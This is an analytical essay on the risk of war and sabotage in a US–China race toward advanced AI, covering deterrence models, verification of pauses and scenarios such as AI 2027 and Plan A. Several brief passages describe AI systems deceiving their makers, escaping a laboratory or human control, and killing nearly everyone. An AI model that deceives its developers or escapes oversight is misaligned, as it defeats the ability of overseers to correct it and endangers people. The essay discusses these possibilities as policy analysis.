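In this example the shift in power happens on its own, but states often become stronger because they decide to arm. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro showed in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the outcome depends on whether a rival can see that decision. If the rival can see it, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the rival can't, the state may try to arm in secret, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

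Suppose an established state now gets 0.6 of the stake each year and its rival gets 0.4, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. If the rival arms openly, the established state attacks and the rival ends up with 0.3, so it doesn't arm openly. If it arms secretly and isn't discovered, it gets 0.8 from next year, which makes undiscovered arming worth 0.76. The rival will be tempted to arm secretly unless the chance of discovery is at least 78 percent.

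For the established state, ignoring a rival that is secretly arming is worth 0.24, and attacking is worth 0.5. It does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of secret arming is above 28 percent. If it attacks when that chance is 30 percent, the rival will not be secretly arming in seven cases out of ten.

Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to be fought against states that aren't arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

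### Would AI shift power that much?

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two reasons to AI and concludes that they, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a leader whose advantage grows by itself could cause the shift in power by interfering with its rivals' projects and building up a decisive military advantage. AI leads do not yet seem to grow by themselves.

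Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power enough to justify a preventive attack. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Nobody can rehearse a first strike on a rival's nuclear forces, and an enormous number of things would have to go right for it to destroy them. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

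In the example of the declining state, nuclear retaliation would also raise the cost of attacking. If war cost that state more than 0.5, attacking would be worth less than 0.1, and peace would hold no matter how far the state's chance of winning was about to fall.

Karl Mueller, in the same collection, accepts that such fears may be unfounded but points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive weapon has the same reason to attack as one that is right. He also gives two reasons an attack may be unlikely. China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case an attack would destroy what China hoped to steal. AGI would also probably take more than a few years to spread through economies and armies, which would make the shift in power more gradual.

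Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got, and that a faster and more transparent race could therefore be safer. The examples above support transparency but not speed. A faster shift leaves less time for confusion, but it is also harder to compensate for.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is cheaper than war, so a state that would never invade its rival might still attack the rival's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to base deterrence on this threat. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Their argument has five steps:

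1. A rival's bid for superintelligence endangers a state whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival may dominate everyone else, and if it fails, nobody may control the AI.
2. The state can detect the bid in time.
3. It can disable the project, by means that range from covertly degrading training runs to physically damaging data centres.
4. Its threat to do this is credible, because stopping the project is worth the risk of retaliation.
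5. The rival, expecting sabotage, doesn't make the bid.

Detection is difficult because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. There is also no agreed point at which ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. Mistaken attacks are more likely when the cost of sabotage is low. If the established state in the earlier example could stop its rival's project at a cost of 0.02, it would do better to strike whenever it put the chance of secret arming above about 6 percent.

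Mueller points out that everyone would notice a large missile strike, but that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain hidden. Secrecy protects the attacker from retaliation, but it also weakens deterrence, because a developer that blames faulty chips for a failed training run has no reason to stop. Secret sabotage can therefore delay a programme without persuading a government to give it up. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, secretly damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and later enriched more. A government might also mistake an accident in its own data centre for an attack.

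More damaging attacks carry a greater risk of escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of attack isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. This may underestimate cyberattacks, which could delay a rival by weeks or months. But a delay isn't enough to deter a rival, and an attack that did lasting damage to a great power's AI industry could start a war.

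Sabotage will also become harder if computing spreads out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a few large data centres now hold most of the world's AI computing power. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by an estimated factor of three to 60 a year. At the low end, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years.

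If sabotage becomes less effective every year, a state considering it has a reason to act early, much like the declining state. The proposal could therefore encourage such attacks, even though it relies on states never having to make them.

Measures that protect against attack can also undermine this kind of deterrence. Mueller lists three ways to prevent an attack on AI development: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the potential attacker. A government that hides and hardens its data centres makes an attack less likely to succeed, but its rival is then less able to deter it from racing.

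### When sabotage is the equilibrium

In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states hold back because they expect sabotage if they don't. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result for the United States and China. If the two countries play the game only once, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each does better by choosing sabotage, regardless of what the other does.

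An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each economy grows by 6 percent if neither state sabotages the other and by 2 percent if both do. If only one does, it grows by 5 percent and its victim by 1 percent. Each state also cares about relative power, so it subtracts half of its rival's growth from its own:

| | State 2 cooperates | State 2 sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | −1.5, 4.5 |
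| State 1 sabotages | 4.5, −1.5 | 1, 1 |

Sabotage slows the saboteur's own growth from 6 to 5 percent, but it hurts the rival much more. If the states gave relative power a weight below 0.2 instead of 0.5, neither would sabotage a rival that cooperated.

This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which is a problem for MAIM. Deterrence works only if holding back makes a state safer, and here it doesn't, because each state would sabotage even a rival that held back.

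Repetition can make restraint possible here, as it did in Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Sabotage raises a state's payoff by 1.5 in the first round, but permanent retaliation then lowers it by 2 in every later round. Restraint can therefore last if states value each round at least 43 percent as much as the one before.

Root finds instead that repetition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. This is plausibly because growth accumulates, so a state that has fallen behind has fewer resources to retaliate with. If a single success is decisive, there may be no later round. Root finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of preemptive strikes also strengthen the incentive to compete and reduce stability.

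Root's final version adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to other groups. These dangers could make cooperation possible, at least on keeping such AI from spreading.

### How long an agreement can last

Under an agreement to pause, states might threaten to respond to a defined breach rather than to sabotage a rival on suspicion. Miles Brundage, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, writes that states that have agreed on safety standards can threaten to enforce them, whereas a preemptive strike is more likely when there are no such standards.

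Gan calculates when two rivals would accept and keep such an agreement. Each can pause its AI development or advance. In his example, the payoffs are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan derives each country's payoff from the chance of catastrophe, the cost of development and the value of controlling the technology. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Without monitoring, both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0.

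Monitoring changes this if it exposes a secret advance while the other country still has time to respond. That country then resumes development, and both get 1.0. An agreement has to pass two tests:

- *Deterrence.* Breaking out unnoticed raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, and discovery lowers it to 1.0. A country therefore keeps to the agreement if the chance of discovery in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.
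- *Participation.* Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

If monitoring exposes a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires mw to be at least 0.383. Each country pays 27 times m for monitoring and will participate only if m is at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit shows that both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

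At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond, which is the follower's catch-up time. This time shrinks as both countries add chips, and 18.9 months into the pause it falls below 6.89 months. More intensive monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

Changing the assumptions moves this date considerably:

| | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
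|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |
| Equal rivals, and only a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

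Shared safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Capping the number of chips would help more, because growth in compute is the only reason the response time shrinks.

Agreements are harder to sustain between near equals. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries have the same capability, any secret advance immediately puts the country that made it ahead. An agreement between them can hold only if a small lead has little value.

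This makes the outlook for the United States and China worse than in the main example. If China's catch-up time starts at eight months, as estimated earlier, rather than 12, interpolating between Gan's results suggests that an agreement would hold for only about four months.

Gan's threshold, a 32 percent chance of discovery, may also be too low for a real government. It removes the incentive to break out, but a country that did so anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Raising the chance of discovery to 90 percent would lower each country's payoff at the start of the pause by 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Both countries would agree to raise it only as far as 49 percent.

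The threat to resume development must also be credible, and it may not be if a race would be very dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The leader would then rather wait than respond to a breakout, so monitoring does not deter one. After about six months of safety research, the risk from a race falls enough to make the threat credible. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can in this case hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

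These dates are illustrations, because Gan has no evidence for the values he gives to survival, control and monitoring. He counts a follower as successful once it overtakes the paused leader. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause does overtake, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, because the follower no longer has anyone to copy. A breakout would then be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself. He also leaves false alarms out of the model, although they are what makes attacking on suspicion dangerous.

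### What inspectors could check

The cost and reliability of monitoring depend on what inspectors can observe. Barnett describes an agreement that would ban AI training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would move large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new ones. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so tracking new ones should be easier than finding those already sold.

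Controlling chips isn't enough if algorithms keep improving. In Gan's model, compute grows fourfold every year. If better algorithms also made each chip three times as productive every year, a secret programme's effective computing power would grow twelvefold a year, doubling roughly every three months. The agreement would then end in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore asks how governments could verify limits on research itself, and lists 28 possible methods. The following examples have precedents:

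- Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978.
- Governments could reward whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.
- An international body could inspect any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this, but no country has ever used the right.

Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, which found that researchers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end H100 chips to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations behind them. No known method could reliably locate every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

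Governments can also get evidence from people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could help advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Automation makes interviews less useful, because governments can't interview a copied AI system or easily find where it is running, but closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Some of the 28 methods aren't ready to use, and others may prove undesirable.

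Governments that fear exposing their secrets may reject even reliable monitoring methods. Gan leaves out this risk and counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, propose the narrower goal of making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. The leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that uses markings, separate hardware or special safety rules to do this. Companies would have a reason to join because membership could give them access to government contracts and markets. Being able to distinguish military from civilian AI could make limits on weapons easier to check, but it wouldn't verify a pause, since a civilian laboratory could break out too.

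### The US–China dialogue

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 include none of these measures. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), add little beyond a plan to meet again in November. The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

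On 10 November, before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in control of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstandings.

The published terms don't limit development, provide for inspections or penalise a breach. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert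 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel could still reduce the danger of attacking by mistake. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Chinese networks, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that this was an accident. But a state that was secretly racing could use the channel to deny it, and its rival would have no agreed way to check.

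## From models to scenarios of world order

A race model shows what follows if its assumptions are true, but a government has to choose a policy before it knows which assumptions are true. Planners therefore turn the main uncertainties into scenarios and look for policies that would work tolerably well in all of them. Scenarios about AI and world order use assumptions from race models, and the numbers in at least one race model come from a group that writes scenarios, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

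### Three ways to describe the future

A *model* is a set of assumptions that imply an outcome. In the earlier example of Gan's equation, a follower takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. The arithmetic is correct even if no real country fits the numbers.

A *forecast* gives an event a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that China catches up by 2030. A single outcome can't prove it wrong, but about seven in ten of the events that a good forecaster puts at 70 percent should happen.

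A *scenario* is a coherent story that planners use to test a plan. For example, officials might work out what they would do if inspectors found an undeclared data centre in 2031. Even an unlikely scenario can be useful, because it gives officials practice in responding.

Readers easily mistake scenarios for forecasts because detail makes a story more vivid, but each added detail also makes the story less likely to come true. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, has about an 11 percent chance of happening in full.

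### Four worlds from two uncertainties

Planners build scenarios by picking the few parameters that determine the kind of race, grouping their values into cases, and working out a political outcome for each case. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method called morphological analysis, in which researchers list the possible values of each parameter and combine them into consistent futures. They developed five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, including one in which AI capabilities level off.

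In a race between states, two uncertainties matter especially: whether leads grow or fade, and whether rivals can verify each other's restraint. Together they give four world orders:

| | Restraint can be verified | Restraint can't be verified |
|---|---|---|
| Leads fade | Arms control between near equals | A close race without end |
| Leads grow | An early bargain, or one dominant state | Dominance or preventive war |

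If technological leads fade and rivals can verify each other's restraint, neither side gains much from cheating, and the great powers can limit dangerous development as they once limited missiles. Without verification, the rivals stay close and keep racing. Power is then widely shared, and the main danger is an accident that harms everyone.

If leads grow, verification alone may not produce a treaty, because each year the leader has less reason to sign. The follower therefore has to bargain early, while it can still threaten sabotage or offer something the leader needs. If restraint also can't be verified, the follower must choose between accepting domination and attacking before it is too late. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence that escaped human control could become the dominant power instead of a state.

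The last step is to try out policies in every world. These scores out of ten, from the leader's point of view, are invented:

| Policy | Fade, verifiable | Fade, not verifiable | Grow, verifiable | Grow, not verifiable | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Accept limits now | 9 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Build monitoring, slow down only if the rival does | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

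(The shortfall is the distance from the best policy in that world.)

The cautious policy in the bottom row is never the best, but it always scores within 2 points of the best. A planner who can't put probabilities on the four worlds has good reason to choose it. A strong enough forecast can favor racing instead. With these scores, and the other three worlds equally likely, racing has the higher expected score once the probability of the bottom-right world exceeds 54 percent.

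### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to build the scenarios in their RAND paper, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, drafted scenarios from existing research, and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They looked for the most consequential futures, not the most probable, and gave no probabilities.

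Their axes are how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it:

| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers in a tight race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing (a war) |

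In the coalition scenario, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. Defensive military uses keep pace with offensive ones, so the balance of power doesn't suddenly collapse. The United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly, deny their adversaries chips and data, and pull further ahead. This scenario depends on two assumptions about the race, that export controls work and that a lead in adoption lasts even though the rivals have AGI too. There is clearer evidence that export controls disrupt supply than that they create a lasting lead.

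Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of who gains power, but their table can't establish this because the outcome is one of its axes, so every outcome appears in both rows. Only the assumptions behind each scenario can make an outcome more plausible in one row than in the other.

The table also has no column for the United States and its adversaries gaining power together at everyone else's expense. Pavel and colleagues considered this outcome but included it in the first two columns, because such gains tend to favour one side. The AI Futures Project later recommended something close to this outcome.

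### From *AI 2027* to Plan A

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's first major scenario, was the team's best guess about what would happen. The team extrapolated trends, ran war games and consulted experts. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, AI takes over most AI research, and evidence then appears that the newest AI is deceiving its makers.

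The story has two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control of the AI, but a small group ends up with enormous power. The story assumes that the American lead is only months, that theft spreads advances quickly, and that AI research speeds up further AI research. The lead is in effect the time the Americans have for safety work, so a close rival leaves them little.

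In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which instead describes what the group thinks should happen, a course it calls Plan A. In this scenario, an agreement delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

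The fullest short account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed to the new scenario. The agreement works in stages:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones, finding an estimated 98.5 percent.
2. They move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
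3. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it for both countries at the same time.
4. During the pause, AI systems at the level of top experts work on making more capable AI safe, inside data centres they can't leave.

By 2040, people trust the AI systems enough to give them a veto over acts such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments still decide ordinary policy.

Plan A also limits economic growth that relies on AI to monitored zones, because unequal growth could start another race. If one country's economy grew by 150 percent a year and its rival's by 100 percent, the ratio of the first to the second would rise about ninefold in ten years. Plan A, an early bargain in the two-axis table, therefore assumes that leads can grow by themselves and that governments can verify restraint.

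China's reasons for signing are plausible. It shares some of the fears, and because it is behind, it would gain from an enforced tie. America's agreement is harder to believe, because America would have to give up its lead. The scenario avoids this difficulty by assuming that America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it realistically would. That assumption is reasonable in a recommendation to the American government, but it means the scenario is not evidence that Washington would agree.

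The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret Chinese programme would succeed below 10 percent, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. But that also depends on how much China would gain from success and lose from failure. If victory is worth 100 and the chance of success is 10 percent, a secret programme is worth trying unless failure would mean a loss of more than about 11. A reader of the scenario objected that China would also gain simply from slowing America down. Plan A therefore needs a credible penalty for cheating as well as good inspections.

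### Letting people play the race

Unlike a written scenario, a game lets its players decide what each government does. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game developed by researchers who study AI risk. Teams act as governments and AI companies and choose policies and research projects, and facilitators tell them the consequences. The paper draws on 43 games over four years, in which players produced different kinds of race.

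Races were common and tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Theft of AI models and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These results are more informative than a story by one author, because people with opposing interests produced them. But the designers had already decided that very powerful AI was possible and which kinds of research led to it. Players also faced no real consequences, and the lessons come from the facilitators' observations rather than controlled experiments.

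*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through a single crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's preparations, but they reveal less about how rivals would behave over a decade, because the race leading up to the crisis is scripted.

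### The countries in between

Most race models have two players. This is a fair simplification for building frontier AI, since the United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity by Späth's figures. But it works poorly for judging what a lead is worth. Alexander describes the other countries that make advanced chips as client states on very short leashes, yet the Dutch delay in restricting lithography sales to China suggests that they have more freedom than that.

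In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2023), two superpowers compete for smaller countries. Each offers a *club good*, such as a payment system or a development bank, which benefits only members. Countries differ in political outlook, and each prefers a club whose rules are close to its own. Members share the costs, so when one country joins, others may follow. The established power chooses its rules first and can't change them after the emerging power responds.

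Suppose outlooks run from 0 to 1, with the established power at 0, the emerging power at 1, and small countries at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A member's payoff is 1 minus its distance from the club's rules, minus an equal share of the club's total cost of 1.2. The middle country depends more on the established power, so its benefit from that power's club is multiplied by 1.2.

| Established power's rules | Emerging power's reply | Middle country joins | Established power's payoff | Emerging power's payoff |
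|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moves its rules to 0.85 | Emerging power | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Keeps its rules at 1 | Established power | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the established power insists on its own rules, its rival can win the middle country with a better offer. The established power can use its first-mover advantage by compromising slightly in advance, since the rival would then lose more by outbidding it than it would gain from the extra member. If the middle country depended on the emerging power instead, the established power would do best to keep its own rules and let that country go. Kikuchi and Liu show that changes in such dependence can produce a world with zero, one, or two dominant clubs. They also note that in 2019 China overtook the United States as the average country's more important trading partner.

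In this model, each small country can join only one club, but real countries often join both. Most members of China's Belt and Road Initiative also belong to the World Bank. Similarly, a country might run a Chinese open-weight AI model on American chips. The one-club assumption fits better if the superpowers force others to choose, for instance by refusing chips to anyone who uses the rival's data centres.

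Späth thinks that no state apart from the United States and China can realistically control every part of its AI supply, and that the others can choose only between forms of what he calls managed dependency. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a 2025 Canadian workshop, looks at the race from the position of one of these other states. One danger it describes is that a country slow to adopt AI declines relative to others, which can happen whichever superpower wins.

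Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a way to measure such dependence. Roughly, if a country uses 10 units of AI computing power and controls 4 of them, its sovereignty in computing is 0.4. They calculate a similar share for frontier models. They use *system dynamics*, which represents an economy as feedback loops with delays. In their model, demand for AI creates a shortage of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The shortage prompts investment, and the new capacity allows more growth, until some resource runs out.

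A country's scarcest resource limits how much computing it can run. If it has chips for 100 units of computing but electricity for only 60, it can run 60. An adversary that destroyed 10 units' worth of chips would not lower that total, but one that cut off 10 units' worth of electricity would reduce it to 50. Clancy and Naugle's diagram includes such attacks alongside each country's efforts to expand, and they mention Iranian drone attacks on data centres as a real example. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve as resources run short, whereas the leads in Sytsma's linear equations can grow forever. They have not yet turned the diagram into a simulation, so these curves are still hypotheses.

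### When a challenger draws level

Political scientists have a much older account of how technological and economic growth changes world order. *Power transition theory*, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, describes the world as a hierarchy in which the strongest state sets most of the rules. According to the theory, war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes those rules becomes nearly as strong as the leader. Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914 is a standard example. Supporters of the theory say the United States overtook Britain without a war because America was broadly satisfied with the existing order.

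Suppose the leader has power of 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, while the challenger has 50 and grows by 6 percent. The challenger catches up after 18 years. If the dangerous period runs from 80 to 120 percent of the leader's strength, it lasts about ten and a half years. Faster growth through AI could shorten this period but would also leave less time to renegotiate the rules.

In race models, near equality is tense because rivals usually try hardest when they are level. Power transition theory and Fearon's theory differ on what happens when leads grow by themselves. Power transition theory suggests a more peaceful world, because a follower that keeps falling behind never reaches parity. In Fearon's theory, the same follower has a reason to attack before it becomes even weaker. Perceptions complicate both predictions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes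 or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger.

Power transition theory also considers whether the challenger is satisfied with the existing order, which most race models omit. In Kikuchi and Liu's model, the established power makes its rules more attractive to small countries, but the emerging power can't join its club. Plan A tries to bring China in by offering it an equal position under joint rules. However, there have been only a handful of transitions between leading powers, and historians can usually find signs of satisfaction once they know that there was no war.

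### Counting one judgement twice

Gan's models can't provide independent support for the AI Futures Project's scenarios, because they share some of the same figures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* takes its 18-month takeoff, from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts, and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group says there that it is highly uncertain about both figures and offers them only "for the sake of example".

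Gan openly calls these numbers judgements, not estimates. But a reader who sees the 75 percent in a scenario group's proposal and then in an economist's table could easily take it for two findings. The table uses the proposal's figure as an input, so it doesn't provide independent evidence for that figure.

The model adds a way to calculate what happens when the inputs change. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule still reduces the danger from 75 to 4 percent. If it lasts less than about 13 months, Gan's calibration fails, because no strength of competition makes companies choose the research spending he assumes. A takeoff that short is a real possibility, since the median estimates in the AI Futures Project's own published forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.

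Plan A's estimate for hidden chips also depends on the speed of takeoff. Alexander reports the group's calculation that a secret programme with 1.5 percent of China's compute would need more than a decade to become decisive. In Gan's model, a programme that starts with 1.5 percent of a full-speed developer's compute, uses all of it for research and gets no new chips would need about 15 years to make the progress that takes 18 months at full speed. The two estimates are similar but not independent, because the 18-month figure comes from the same group. If the full-speed takeoff took nine months instead, the secret programme would need less than six years, but Plan A has to hold for 11, from 2029 to 2040.

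Gan also proposes testing Plan A with his agreement model, using a lag and a catch-up time from the same forecasters. A five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in his main example, or even the 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring. The difference doesn't refute Plan A, because a cheating country in his model can use all its compute, while inspectors in Plan A would watch nearly all of it. A test that uses the forecasters' own numbers can still expose a contradiction within a scenario, but passing it shows only that the scenario is consistent.

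AI scenarios could be improved by following climate research, whose socio-economic pathways combine stories about society with carefully modelled baselines. The Centre for Future Generations cites these pathways as a precedent. Climate scientists can check their physical models against long temperature records, but nobody has a record of past AI takeoffs. Measurements of how much AI now speeds up research could still replace some of the borrowed judgements.

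### Precise stories and self-fulfilling races

In Plan A, every American receives a yearly dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These figures are far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. The AI Futures Project itself moved its expected dates earlier within three months of publishing its forecasting model.

The group defends the detail by arguing that it exposes weak plans. Lawfare, which interviewed the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the method "scenario scrutiny", meaning that writers test a policy by working out how it would operate in practice. For example, a year-by-year story has to specify who counts the chips, which a vague call for cooperation can leave out. This defence is convincing for the mechanisms but much less so for the dates and sums of money. Detail can also hide a missing alternative. One reader of *AI 2040* noticed that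 the US government never takes over the AI companies, although it would have the motive and probably the legal power.

A more serious criticism is that stories about a race help to cause one. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Scenarios do reach people in power. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

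A story could change a government's choice in the stag hunt from Abraham and colleagues' model, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the stag hunt, with a danger of 30, a government holds back if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. A story that lowered this belief from 70 to 50 percent would lead it to race. But if the same story also convinced the government that the danger was 45, the threshold would fall to 40 percent, and the government would still hold back. *AI 2027* describes both a rival close behind and a disaster for everyone, so it could make a race more or less likely.

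Nobody has measured what lesson governments draw from such scenarios. Not publishing them would also carry risk, since officials would still have to guess what their rivals will do. Writers can reduce the risk by describing how restraint might succeed in as much detail as they describe the race. This is the best argument for publishing something like Plan A, even if its dates are wrong.
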